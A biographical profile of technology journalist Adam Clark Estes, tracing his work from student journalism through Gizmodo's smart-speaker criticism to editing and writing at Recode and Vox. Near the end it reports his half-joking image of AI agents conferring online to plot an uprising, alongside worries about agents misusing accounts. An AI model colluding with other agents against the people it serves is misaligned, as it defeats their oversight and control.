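# Adam Clark Estes: a technology journalist's career from The Atlantic Wire and Gizmodo to Vox

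## The Atlantic Wire, Motherboard and Gizmodo, to 2020

Adam Clark Estes is an American technology journalist and the senior technology correspondent at Vox, a US news site that opened in 2014 and became known for explaining the background to the news. He also writes its weekly newsletter, User Friendly, about making technology work for its users. He joined Vox in 2020, according to an announcement that Ahmed (2023) reprinted in *Walsh and Estes take on new editorial roles at Vox* when the site promoted him. Before that, he spent most of the 2010s at Gizmodo, a technology and gadget news site founded in 2002.

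The Gizmodo work closest to Estes's later reporting on AI covers voice assistants and the home speakers that run them. Voice assistants are software, such as Alexa, Siri or Google Assistant, that answers spoken requests.

### Early posts, 2010 to 2013

Estes began in student journalism at Harvard College, where he was an editor at the Crimson, the student newspaper, and president of Current, a national student magazine in partnership with Newsweek. *Adam Clark Estes*, his staff biography at the online magazine Salon, lists two other editing jobs, at Let's Go Publications and at IvyGate, a blog of Ivy League news and gossip.

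By February 2010 Estes was at the Huffington Post, which was just opening a college news section. *At HuffPost, the Old College Try* (2010), a Columbia Journalism Review report on the launch, gives his title as citizen journalism coordinator. He wrote to the magazine that about 30 students would cover college issues as photojournalists and videographers, with weekly assignments and "daily access to HuffPost editors." He told the New York Observer that he had a small budget for equipment and costs, but that the students "won't be paid on a traditional story-by-story basis." Adweek's *HuffPost Citizen Journalism Editor 'A Big Fan Of Paying Student Journalists'* repeated his answer with some irony. Salon's biography calls him the Huffington Post's social news editor, presumably a later title.

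A year later, he was writing quick posts on the day's news for Salon, where technology was only one of his subjects. His posts from February 2011 ranged from the Grammys to Egypt's revolution, and many were about Jon Stewart. In March, after the earthquake in Japan, he asked where the robots were at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant.

Estes spent two years at The Atlantic, according to Talking Biz News, a trade site that covers business journalists. He wrote for the magazine's news site, The Atlantic Wire, about what Talking Biz News calls "the intersecting worlds of media and technology." In 2011, he covered a proposal that three speakers had made at a hacker camp that summer to land a hacker on the Moon by 2034, after setting up an open satellite network and sending a crew into orbit. Estes was more interested in the publicity than the rocketry. In a passage that the blog Afflictor preserves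 on its *Adam Clark Estes* page, he suggested that "crazy-sounding plans" might be how older hackers meant to win back attention from LulzSec, a younger group then in the headlines.

He was also an associate editor at Motherboard, Vice's science and technology site. Vice's *Adam Clark Estes* page lists articles from the first months of 2013 on drones, 3D-printed guns, the F-35 fighter's weight and Bitcoin's fall from a peak of $266. When the federal firearms bureau doubted whether printed guns were "consistently reliable," Estes called to ask what the phrase meant. George Semonick, a program manager, told him that a gun should last "years or generations." Estes's headline on a new Pentagon surveillance camera, "Drone Surveillance Just Got Scary Awesome," combined enthusiasm with unease.

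Talking Biz News lists The Atlantic and Motherboard as successive jobs, but when Estes joined Gizmodo, its editors wrote in *New Faces, New Places* that he had been "pulling double duty" at the two. The dates fit Gizmodo's version better. He was still at Salon in March 2011 and joined Gizmodo a little over two years later. His two years at The Atlantic fill nearly all of that time, and his Motherboard articles date from the same period.

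### Gizmodo and its owners

Gizmodo announced Estes's hiring on the day that Matt Novak moved his Paleofuture blog there from Smithsonian magazine, which dates the post to about the end of May 2013. Estes was to start as a senior writer the following week, around early June. Gizmodo was broadening its coverage under a new editor in chief, Geoff Manaugh, who came from the architecture site BLDGBLOG. In the post, the editors promised stories on systems, cities, buildings and art alongside the usual gear. Estes had the more conventional role of "bolstering our tech coverage," and the editors praised his takes as "whip-smart, informed, opinionated."

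He rose to news editor while Gizmodo still belonged to Gawker Media, Nick Denton's blog company. In 2016 the wrestler Hulk Hogan won a privacy suit against the company, and it went into Chapter 11 bankruptcy. That August the broadcaster Univision bought Gizmodo and five of its sister sites. Gawker.com, the gossip site the company was named after, closed. According to Talking Biz News, Estes became senior editor in September 2016. He kept that title after Univision sold the sites to the private equity firm Great Hill Partners in 2019, and besides editing he continued to blog and make videos about the future.

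### Writing against the smart speaker

In July 2019 a Google subcontractor leaked more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings to the Belgian public broadcaster VRT. The subcontractor's job was to transcribe the recordings to help improve the software. Google responded with a blog post. In an article about that response, which Gizmodo Australia also ran, Estes argued that Google was angry about the wrong thing.

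In its post, Google treated the leak as a security breach, writing that a reviewer had "violated our data security policies" and that it would take action. Estes thought this read "like a scolding." He pointed out that the practice was already known and that Amazon and Apple had admitted to it too. He also noted that Google said it needs reviewers so that its products work in many languages, without mentioning that people review the English recordings as well. He was more bothered by how many of the clips should not have existed. An assistant is supposed to record only after it hears a wake phrase such as "Hey Google," but VRT's journalists had listened to more than a thousand excerpts and found 153 in which nobody had clearly given the command.

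Some of his arithmetic is loose. From VRT's count he concluded that "maybe 10 per cent" of what Google records is material it should not have, though 153 out of slightly more than a thousand is nearer 15 per cent. Both figures describe only clips that Google had already picked out for human review. If Google sends reviewers the recordings its software finds hard, accidental ones could be much more common among those clips than among all recordings. His use of Google's own figure was sounder. The company said that about 0.2 per cent of audio snippets go to reviewers, and Estes compared this with the billion devices that can query the assistant. One snippet from each device would give reviewers two million to hear.

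MIT Technology Review (2019) covered the same leak more soberly and included two points that Estes's article lacks. The clips contained people's addresses and what sounded like a woman in distress, and Google's privacy policy page did not mention that human contractors were listening. That omission is arguably more damaging than anything in Estes's piece, because it concerns what users could have known beforehand. Estes wrote less soberly, offering his readers the option of throwing the speaker into the ocean and then telling them that this future is "the one you have to live in."

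Estes was advising people against smart speakers by December 2017, when he wrote *Don't Buy Anyone an Echo* for Gizmodo. Slashdot, a technology discussion site, posted an extract under his name on 5 December. The article, about Amazon's line of Alexa speakers, was part of Grinch Week, a holiday series on what not to give. It began by retracting Gizmodo's earlier praise. Three years before, the site had called the Echo "the most innovative device Amazon's made in years," and Estes now told readers to ignore anything good it had ever said about smart speakers. Discounts had brought the cheapest models down to about $30, and he worried that at that price people would buy them for cousins who had never weighed the risk.

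His first argument was that anything connecting a home to the internet should make life easier. He allowed that some devices do, such as Philips Hue bulbs, which dim from a phone, and the Nest thermostat, which learns its owner's habits. But a speaker that reports the weather only replaces a glance out of the window. He wrote of the ordinary light switch, "What happens between you and the switch stays with you and the switch," and thought it already worked very well.

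The rest was about privacy, and he cited four pieces of evidence. Amazon had handed over Echo data in a murder case earlier that year. When Gizmodo asked the FBI in 2016 whether it wiretapped Echos, the FBI would neither confirm nor deny it. A bug had made one Google Home Mini record everything in a technology reporter's house for dozens of hours. And Wired had reported that a hacker installed malware on an Echo and streamed its audio to a remote server. Estes noted that this last hack needed physical access and worked only on devices from before 2017, and he conceded that nobody had yet seen a major hack of smart speakers.

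So Estes had evidence that such a device could be turned against its owner by a court order, a fault or an intruder with time alone in the room. In his boldest sentence he went further, saying that a buyer pays a huge company for the privilege of being under surveillance. A few paragraphs later he denied being "Tin Foil Hat Man" and said he was not trying to convince anyone that Amazon was spying on their every move. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and his evidence supports the milder one. It was enough to support his modest advice that readers could take the risk for themselves if they liked, but should think hard before passing it on to somebody else.

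Within a week, Brad Stone of Bloomberg took issue with a Gizmodo story that was apparently this one. In *Is Alexa Really Eavesdropping On You?*, Stone (2017) told readers not to worry. He had installed Alexa speakers throughout his home and bought them for family members, which Estes had warned against.

On 10 April 2019, three Bloomberg reporters revealed that Amazon employed thousands of people around the world to help improve Alexa, and that these workers listened to recordings from Echo owners' homes and offices. The privacy blogger Dissent (2019) posted the opening of the report the same day in *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa*. A couple of weeks later, Bloomberg reported that some Amazon staff could see users' geographic coordinates. Gizmodo published *The Terrible Truth About Alexa* soon after. Estes very probably wrote it, because the writer claims a place among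 the "Skeptical tech bloggers like me" who had been warning about these machines, and continues the argument of 2017.

Some of the new evidence came from Estes's own Amazon account. Amazon lets users read a history of what they have said to Alexa, and among his requests for omelette recipes were repeated entries reading "Text not available—audio was not intended for Alexa." Each was a false alarm. The essay explains that a speaker runs a very simple program that only listens for the wake word. When that program detects what seems to be the word, it sends the audio that follows to a far more capable program on the company's servers. The second program may then determine that nobody was talking to Alexa, but by that time the audio has left the house. Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in an interview for the piece that "you do not have final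 control over when it gets activated."

This argument is better than the one from 2017 because it doesn't depend on a hacker. It also led Estes to ask how companies train such software, a question on which experts differed. Alex Rudnicky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who had worked on speech recognition since the 1980s, defended the use of human reviewers. In really hard cases, he said, "you need a human to tell you what was going on," and among ten million users the chance that a listener traces a clip to one person is tiny. Amazon's spokesperson said that staff annotated only "an extremely small number of interactions." Estes accepted that human review is essential to developing the technology but still found it creepy. He could have made a stronger reply, since Rudnicky's reassurance assumes that the listener knows only the voice, and the essay had just reported that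 some employees had coordinates.

Changing the settings did not solve the problem either, because a user could stop Amazon from using recordings to develop new features but not from keeping them for other purposes. Apple attached a random identifier to Siri requests and did not link it to the customer's Apple ID, which was better for privacy and, Estes guessed, might be one reason so many people thought Siri was terrible. Half a dozen experts told him that the United States needed stronger privacy law. One of them, Norman Sadeh of Carnegie Mellon, said that without it, Amazon might recognise people by voice alone and build "extremely extensive profiles" of their habits. Amazon already held a patent on reading a speaker's emotions from tone and volume to choose advertisements, though the essay acknowledges that such a system was still hypothetical.

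The article has fewer jokes than Grinch Week and many more interviews. Estes repeatedly admits that he wanted the technology to work, since talking to a computer had seemed "a really cool thing in the 90s." The article ends with a difficulty for critics of the technology. Alexa improves by learning from its users, so the more users the privacy problem drives away, the worse Alexa will be.

### The disappointed customer

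Much of his other Gizmodo writing was consumer journalism, often from the perspective of a dissatisfied owner. "Why I Regret Upgrading To An iPhone XS," from around the turn of 2019, is typical. In the opening, which appears on Kotaku Australia's *Adam Clark Estes* page with several similar pieces, he writes that after a little over three months the phone was still "beautiful, fast, a joy to use," but a growing network of scratches on its glass was driving him crazy. He describes only his own phone, which is little evidence of how the model held up in general. But a reviewer with a week's loan would miss this kind of fault, because the first scratches were almost too small to see.

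Other pieces on the page are similarly practical. He was disappointed by a new Chromecast, Google's device for streaming to a television, which he found at the bottom of a bag someone handed him as he left a company event. When a leaked Apple memo promised one-day repairs for the faulty keyboards on newer MacBooks, he told owners to get theirs fixed. He was still a senior editor at Gizmodo when Recode, Vox's technology section, hired him as its deputy editor in 2020.

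## Editing technology and climate coverage at Recode and Vox, from 2020

Vox Media, the company behind Vox, had already changed Recode's purpose by the time Estes arrived. Kara Swisher and Walt Mossberg founded the site in January 2014, after leaving All Things Digital, a technology site they had run for Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal. Recode covered the business of Silicon Valley and broke a good deal of news for a small readership. When Vox Media bought it in May 2015, Fortune (2015) put its monthly US audience at 1.5 million, against 53.2 million for Vox Media's other sites. Vox Media already covered technology at one of those sites, The Verge, so it kept Recode on industry news and moved Recode's product coverage and reviewers to The Verge.

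A year later Recode's new editor in chief, Dan Frommer, told Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about journalism, that he saw an opening for a "business site that uses tech as our lens." In September 2018 Recode had 1.36 million visitors, half as many as a year before and slightly fewer than when Vox Media bought it, according to figures that Nieman Lab reprinted. The company said that the audience for its podcasts, newsletters and conferences had grown.

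In May 2019, Vox Media moved Recode onto Vox's website and renamed it Recode by Vox. In a joint statement explaining the merger, Swisher and Ezra Klein of Vox wrote that Recode came from a period when reporters covered technology through product releases and earnings reports, while Vox existed to give the news its context, and that a handful of West Coast companies now supplied much of that context. They promised, in a passage quoted by Talking Biz News, that "the lens and ambition of Recode's journalism will widen." In *Vox Media integrates Recode with flagship brand, four years after purchase* (Deighton, 2019), a company spokesperson said reporters would spend less time on "incremental Silicon Valley business changes" and more on how the companies affected society, politics and culture. Deighton saw a drawback, since readers and advertisers would find it harder to tell Recode from The Verge.

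Samantha Oltman came from BuzzFeed News to edit the new Recode. By the end of 2019 her team was preparing a project on the ethics of technology that would involve readers, because people's experiences with technology "are so personal," as Vox's director of audience, Blair Hickman, told Nieman Lab. This approach suited Estes better than the old Recode would have, because his most substantial work at Gizmodo had been about how devices affected their owners.

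### From deputy editor to editor

The hiring notice in Talking Biz News is undated, but Vox published an article by Estes on 25 March 2020, so he had probably started by then. In the May 2023 announcement that Ahmed reprinted, Vox wrote that he "was soon promoted to editor of Recode," but earlier announcements suggest that the promotion took two years or more.

Oltman still held the senior job at Recode in early 2022. Ahmed (2022) reported her new title that January in *Oltman named Recode senior editor, Stewart named Vox senior correspondent*, and she used it in a 2 March note to the newsroom, which Roush (2022) reproduced in *Kim joins Vox to cover billionaires*. In May she became editorial director of the science, climate and Recode teams. The announcement, which Roush (2022) posted on 7 May in *Oltman promoted to editorial director of Vox science, climate and Recode*, still refers to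 "deputy editor Adam Clark Estes," so he most likely became editor after that date and before 6 March 2023, when Vox retired the Recode name.

This isn't certain. The sentence about Estes covers Oltman's three years at Vox and may use the title he held for most of that time. He could conceivably have become editor in January 2022, when she became senior editor, but her departure for a larger job in May is the more obvious reason for his promotion.

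Her new job also brought the technology and climate staff under one director. Vox wrote in its release that she would strengthen coverage of health, the environment, biodiversity and the Covid-19 pandemic. The arrangement may explain why a technology editor worked on a series about a river.

### Two articles on internet infrastructure

Editors rarely get bylines for the stories they edit, so the clearest evidence of Estes's work in these years is his own writing. He published *Why the internet (probably) won't break during the coronavirus pandemic* in March 2020, when millions of Americans had just begun working from home and some of them, seeing faces freeze on Zoom, wondered whether the network could cope. Estes distinguished the internet from the services that run on it. He expected the internet to hold up because it can route data around congestion, as drivers steer around a traffic jam.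 He was less sure about the services, one of which was Facebook, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had admitted that the company was "just trying to keep the lights on."

Cloudflare, an internet performance and security company, had measured an 18 percent rise in US traffic between 1 January and 22 March. In Seattle, the quietest night hours in March were busier than the daytime peaks in January. Yet the average American download speed on 22 March was about the same as in mid-December, according to Ookla, which runs speed tests. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told Estes that a network able to survive a few hours of Super Bowl traffic should survive weeks of it, because networks do not wear out as a car does when driven too fast for too long.

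Estes expected any trouble to arise nearer the reader's house. Most American homes get internet access through cable systems designed to deliver television, which have far less capacity for uploads than for downloads. Video calls need that upload capacity. If other people in the house are streaming a film and playing a game, packets of data also queue at the router, and each queue on the way to the server adds a few milliseconds of delay. Justine Sherry, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told him that this delay, or latency, worried her more than the prospect of the internet failing. Estes advised readers to check how many devices were using the connection and to ask a fibre provider about equal upload and download speeds.

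His figures support the argument that the network as a whole was coping, but they don't show how badly video calls were suffering. Ookla's number was for downloads, and he gave no measurements for uploads or latency, the weak points he had identified. Some of his reassurance also came from companies with capacity to sell, including Amazon's cloud business. Sherry was confident in Amazon because it handles Black Friday every year, but Estes pushed back a little, noting that its website had crashed during its own Prime Day sale in 2018. He also reported that Microsoft's Teams had gained 12 million users in a week and then begun to have outages almost daily.

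The article is much calmer than Estes's Gizmodo columns on smart speakers. He mostly explains how the network works and spends little time telling readers how to feel about it.

Estes returned to home internet connections in *The pandemic is speeding up the space internet race*, also from 2020. In early March, days before American cities began to shut down, Elon Musk had given new details of Starlink, the satellite broadband service his company SpaceX was building. Estes argued that the pandemic had increased demand for such connections while SpaceX and Amazon were competing to put networks in orbit. He covered the same subject that October in a seven-minute Recode podcast episode, *The Internet, From Space*. The phrase "speeding up" in the article's title is suitably modest, since Musk's plans predated the shutdowns. A satellite link also avoids the ageing cable that Estes had worried about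 in March, although the network he was describing was still unfinished.

### The end of the Recode name

On 6 March 2023, Vox retired the Recode name in a post by Estes, *A new era of technology coverage on Vox* (Vox, 2023). He wrote that some readers had found Vox's sub-brands confusing, which was "the exact opposite of what Vox strives for." The same reporters would keep covering Silicon Valley, its struggle with Washington, the future of work and the media, and he hoped they would collaborate more with Vox's "politics wonks" and "science nerds." Roush (2023) reported in *Vox is retiring the Recode brand* that Vox dropped another name, The Goods, at the same time.

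Brian Morrissey gave a less flattering explanation in *RIP Recode*, published in his media-business newsletter, The Rebooting. He agreed that Recode had become a confusing sub-brand, but thought its end was inevitable once Mossberg had retired in 2017 and Swisher had begun writing for The New York Times in 2018. Recode lost half its visitors in the year to September 2018, which is consistent with his explanation but doesn't show that the founders' departures were the cause. The company's own explanation in 2019 was that readers' interests had changed. Estes thanked both founders in his post and mentioned that they had moved on, but didn't give that as a reason.

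### The promotion and the Colorado River

Two months later, on 11 May, Vox (2023) announced that Estes would become senior editor managing technology and climate coverage. He would work under Bryan Walsh, who became editorial director for the technology, climate and world teams and for Future Perfect, Vox's section on how to do the most good. Swati Sharma, the editor in chief, called Estes "uniquely capable of helping shape coverage that meets the moment," which is normal praise for a promotion notice. The only specific achievement Vox named was his "pivotal role" in shaping its climate coverage, "including a sweeping package on the Colorado River."

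Vox did not list the articles in the package, but three it published in April 2023 fit the description. The blog Water Politics reposted them. Other reporters wrote the articles, and Vox credits Estes with helping to shape the coverage as a whole.

All three concern the Colorado River, which supplies 40 million people and no longer holds enough water for them. In 1922, negotiators for seven western states divided up the river after badly overestimating its flow, and a warming climate has since dried out the basin. In *The Worst-Case Scenario For Drought On The Colorado River*, Vox's reporter asked how much further the decline could go. The flow at Lees Ferry, a measuring point in Arizona, averaged 14.76 million acre-feet a year between 1906 and 2018 (an acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot). From 2000 to 2021, it averaged 12.3 million. Researchers had reconstructed older droughts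 from tree rings and historical records, then used climate models to estimate how warming would change them. They recommended planning for a shortfall of 20 to 30 million acre-feet over five years.

The danger in such a drought is "dead pool," when a reservoir falls below the lowest openings in its dam and no water can pass downstream. The reporter also found some grounds for hope in 28 water utilities that had cut their deliveries by 18 percent over two decades while the population they served grew by 24 percent.

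Saving water in cities has a limited effect because households use just 13 percent of the river's water. *The Colorado River Is Going Dry…To Feed Cows*, another article in the group, reports that 70 percent goes to alfalfa, hay and other cattle feed. Utah uses 68 percent of its available water on alfalfa, which brings in 0.2 percent of the state's income. The article attributes this to western water law, under which whoever used the water first has the strongest claim to it, but keeps that claim only by continuing to use it. A farmer who saves water may therefore lose the right to it. Farmers in California's Imperial Valley pay $20 an acre-foot, while users in nearby San Diego County pay around $1,000. Nick Hagerty, an economist at Montana State University, proposed that the federal government hold a reverse auction, in which users name the price at which they would give up some of their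 water. The reporter thought people would also have to eat less meat and dairy in the long run.

For the remaining article, *Large Amounts of U.S. Food Grown Using Water From A River*, a reporter visited the Imperial Valley and Yuma, Arizona. Together with the Coachella Valley, these areas grow as much as 90 percent of America's leafy vegetables between November and March, using about a third of the river's flow. Many farmers had already installed sprinklers or drip irrigation and levelled their fields with lasers. "I'm not sure how much less water I can use," said Jack Vessey, whose family has farmed in the valley for four generations. Saving water also does some harm. Runoff from the fields feeds the Salton Sea, a lake that many birds depend on, and as the farms waste less, the lake shrinks and exposes beaches that give off toxic dust. The reporter spent weeks looking for a good solution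 and had not found one.

In its headline for this piece, preserved by Water News Network, Vox warned readers that they were "Going to Pay for the Century-Old Mistake" behind the river's decline. But most of the Imperial Valley's farmland grows alfalfa and grasses for livestock, according to the article on cattle feed, and some growers said they would cut those crops first because the crops earn less. Winter salad may therefore be safer than the headline implies, at least until the water cuts exceed what farmers can save by growing less feed.

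### Artificial intelligence on the technology desk

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when Estes was probably already editor of Recode. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request, was regularly in the news by the time he wrote the March 2023 post. The post set out editorial plans and contained no reporting on AI. Estes mentioned AI in the second sentence and later warned of "unexpected consequences we're discovering in real time," but did not say what they were. He listed AI's "creep into the mainstream" last among the section's new subjects, after technology's role in fighting climate change and the reinvention of American cities.

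Others on the desk did that work. Shira Tarlo put together "The rise of artificial intelligence, explained," a guide to how ChatGPT and the image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL-E were changing daily life and work. In November 2023, three days after OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Vox's Peter Kafka discussed the upheaval on his podcast with Kevin Roose of The New York Times. Ivy.fm's *Podcasts about vox recode* lists the episode under the show's old title, Recode Media, although Estes had promised a new name in March. Estes has no credit on the guide or the episode.

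## Senior technology correspondent: the newsletter and the turn to AI

After his May 2023 promotion, Estes managed technology and climate coverage, but he has since gone back to writing. Vox's *Newsletters* page gives his title as senior technology correspondent and lists User Friendly under his name. The page is undated, but it advertises a newsletter on the lessons liberals should take from "their election defeat," so it must be later than November 2024. By October 2025, Estes was publishing roughly a column a week. He probably changed jobs between mid-2023 and autumn 2025, and may well have started the newsletter then too.

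Vox may have a new owner too. Wikipedia lists the owner as Lupa Systems, James Murdoch's investment company, but Wikipedia alone is weak evidence.

Vox promises that Estes's newsletter, User Friendly, will "make sure tech is working for you, instead of overwhelming you." The newsletter is about the people who have to live with technology. His author biography at the magazine Mother Jones focuses more on what companies are building, naming augmented reality, space internet and greener technology.

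Estes wrote about space internet again in March 2025, in *The Elon Musk company you should be worried about right now* (Estes, 2025). He had covered Starlink in 2020 as one side of a race between SpaceX and Amazon, but his concern was now political. According to the column's subheading, the Trump administration "appears to be giving" Starlink preferential treatment, and Estes argued that Musk was making moves that could change how millions of Americans get online. His opening sentence went further, describing a plan by Musk "to entangle his companies with the workings of the federal government." A favourable government decision would support the subheading, but the opening is also a claim about Musk's intentions, which are harder to establish. As in his pandemic articles, Estes related the subject to the reader's own internet connection.

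### How much of the beat is AI

Vox's *Technology* page from the end of 2025 lists nine pieces by Estes, the oldest from about the start of October. Four are plainly about AI, covering jobs, OpenAI's web browser, the industry's possible downfall and children who befriend ChatGPT. A piece on Elon Musk's new online encyclopedia, Grokipedia, could count as a fifth, because his chatbot Grok writes the entries.

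The other four are about podcasts, Instagram, buy-now-pay-later loans and people who give up their smartphones. For the podcast piece, he stopped listening to podcasts for a month to see what would happen. He used a similar method at Gizmodo, where he often reported on a product by describing his life with it.

AI was his most frequent subject that autumn, though it made up only about half of his output. In March 2023 he had put it last in his list of the technology section's new subjects. Nine pieces from one season don't show when his attention shifted. His colleagues were also writing about AI, and a technology correspondent who avoided it in late 2025 would have been unusual. The same page includes their pieces on AI's links to electricity bills, nuclear weapons, health care, Hollywood and the voices of dead celebrities.

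### The interview on jobs

On 28 November 2025, Vox published *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs*, Estes's interview with Neil Thompson, a principal research scientist at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Lab. Thompson studies how automation changes the value of labour and why returns on the most advanced AI models may diminish. Estes introduced him as someone whose work had "pushed back on the idea that automation is always bad for workers."

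Estes began by reporting that the United States had more than 150,000 layoffs in October, the worst October in over two decades, and that "about 50,000 of those have been attributed to AI." Job cuts in 2025 had already exceeded those of any year since 2020.

Estes's figure for AI is probably a mistake. His totals match those of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts the job cuts employers announce each month. The firm attributed about 48,000 cuts to AI for the first ten months of 2025, but only about 31,000 for October. AI would then account for a fifth of the October cuts, not the third that Estes's wording implies. Both figures rely on the reasons employers gave, and Estes warned that it was too soon to know how much AI was to blame, "even if companies are blaming AI in public statements."

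Estes then asked Thompson which of two views was right. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and Brookings had argued that AI was disrupting the labour market no more than the internet or personal computers had, and that recent graduates were losing out because of troubles in particular sectors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had warned that AI might eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs. The two views are compatible, since the researchers were describing the labour market so far and Amodei was talking about what might happen to it. Later in the interview, Estes overstated Amodei's prediction when he asked Thompson about people who say that AI will take "half our jobs."

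Thompson guessed that two things were happening at once, the first being that AI was actually replacing workers. In customer service, for example, he said AI systems "seem awfully good at those tasks," and he expected them to take over some jobs.

As a second explanation, he suspected that some companies were cutting jobs for other reasons and partly blaming AI, because he would be surprised if AI could yet do as much as the reported job losses implied. He thought others might be "cutting the jobs in advance with an aim to do more AI," and waiting to see how it went.

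These last two possibilities affect workers differently. A company that only blames AI would have cut the jobs anyway, while one that cuts early expects AI to take over work it can't do yet, and may have to hire people again if that doesn't happen. Layoff statistics count both kinds of cuts together with the customer-service jobs that AI has actually taken over. Thompson didn't estimate the size of each group, and he called his account a guess.

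Layoff statistics also leave out jobs that employers decide not to create. A company that expects AI to do a job next year can leave it unfilled, which would be a form of Thompson's early cutting. If many companies did this, recent graduates would probably suffer first. The Yale and Brookings researchers had attributed that group's difficulties to particular sectors.

### From the browser to the agent

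Estes's other AI columns are more often about products. In October 2025 he wrote about ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, under the headline "ChatGPT's new mission is to fix the broken web." The subheading called Atlas "a glimpse into the future, even if it doesn't work right." AllMind AI's *ChatGPT's new mission is to fix the broken web*, a short summary of the column, also mentions Comet, a rival browser from the AI company Perplexity, and a subscription price of about $20 a month. Both browsers can carry out tasks on the web for the user as well as find pages.

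Software that acts for its user in this way is called an AI agent. Estes was much more impressed when he returned to the subject in Vox's *AI agents could change your life* (5 February 2026). He reported that some smart people saw "another ChatGPT moment," this time spread over several products. It had begun in December with the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, and continued with Claude Cowork, a simpler version for other office workers. The next products were OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that had already changed its name twice, and Moltbook, a social media site where the agents post and reply to one another. OpenAI had meanwhile released a desktop app for its agent, Codex.

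Estes thought there was "good reason to be excited." A programmer could now put large numbers of agents to work on a piece of software. Chris Callison-Burch, who teaches a popular class on AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told him that people could build almost anything they could imagine. Callison-Burch called it "an incredibly exciting time to use computers," but added, "Be cautious, be cautious, be cautious."

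The two columns appeared only about three months apart. They differ in tone partly because of the products, since a browser for the general public is a harder test than a tool for programmers, who can check and fix the results. But the agents had also improved quickly, and Estes revised his judgment accordingly.

Estes listed the domestic dangers first. An agent works by taking over its owner's computer and getting into the owner's accounts, and he asked what would happen if it logged into a bank account, shared passwords or deleted all the family photos. He had a similar worry about smart speakers, that people let them into their homes without thinking hard enough about what the devices could access. An agent can access much more than a speaker, and that access is harder to give up. When an Echo mishears its wake word, it records something it didn't need, but an agent can't do much at all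 without its owner's files and accounts.

### Money, children and catastrophe

The column on the industry's finances ran the same autumn under the headline "Don't get too excited about AI's downfall." Its subheading, "In this scary economy, everything is computer," borrows a remark Trump made in a Tesla at the White House in March 2025, during the photo opportunity Estes had mentioned in his Starlink column. The headline is a warning to people who would enjoy watching the industry fail. Estes did not treat a crash as certain. In the Thompson interview, he mentioned an "AI bubble" only as one of many unknowns about AI, along with whether its most ambitious promises would be met.

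He took a firmer position on children. His column ran under the headline "We shouldn't let kids be friends with ChatGPT," with the subheading "OpenAI still isn't doing enough to protect young people." Editors often write headlines, so the wording may not be his, but it is the clearest statement about AI safety attached to any of his autumn columns.

None of the nine pieces from that autumn has a headline about AI catastrophe or AI law. Other writers at Vox were covering both. Eric Levitz wrote "The most likely AI apocalypse," Joshua Keating wrote about AI and nuclear weapons, and Future Perfect examined whether a California law requiring transparency from AI companies would prevent major disasters. Estes therefore had less reason to take up those subjects in a newsletter about everyday technology, and their absence from a few months of columns is little evidence of his opinions.

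He did touch on catastrophe in the February 2026 column. After discussing passwords and family photos, he half-jokingly imagined agents conferring online "to plot some sort of uprising." This comes just after Callison-Burch's call for caution, but the professor doesn't mention an uprising in the quoted remarks.
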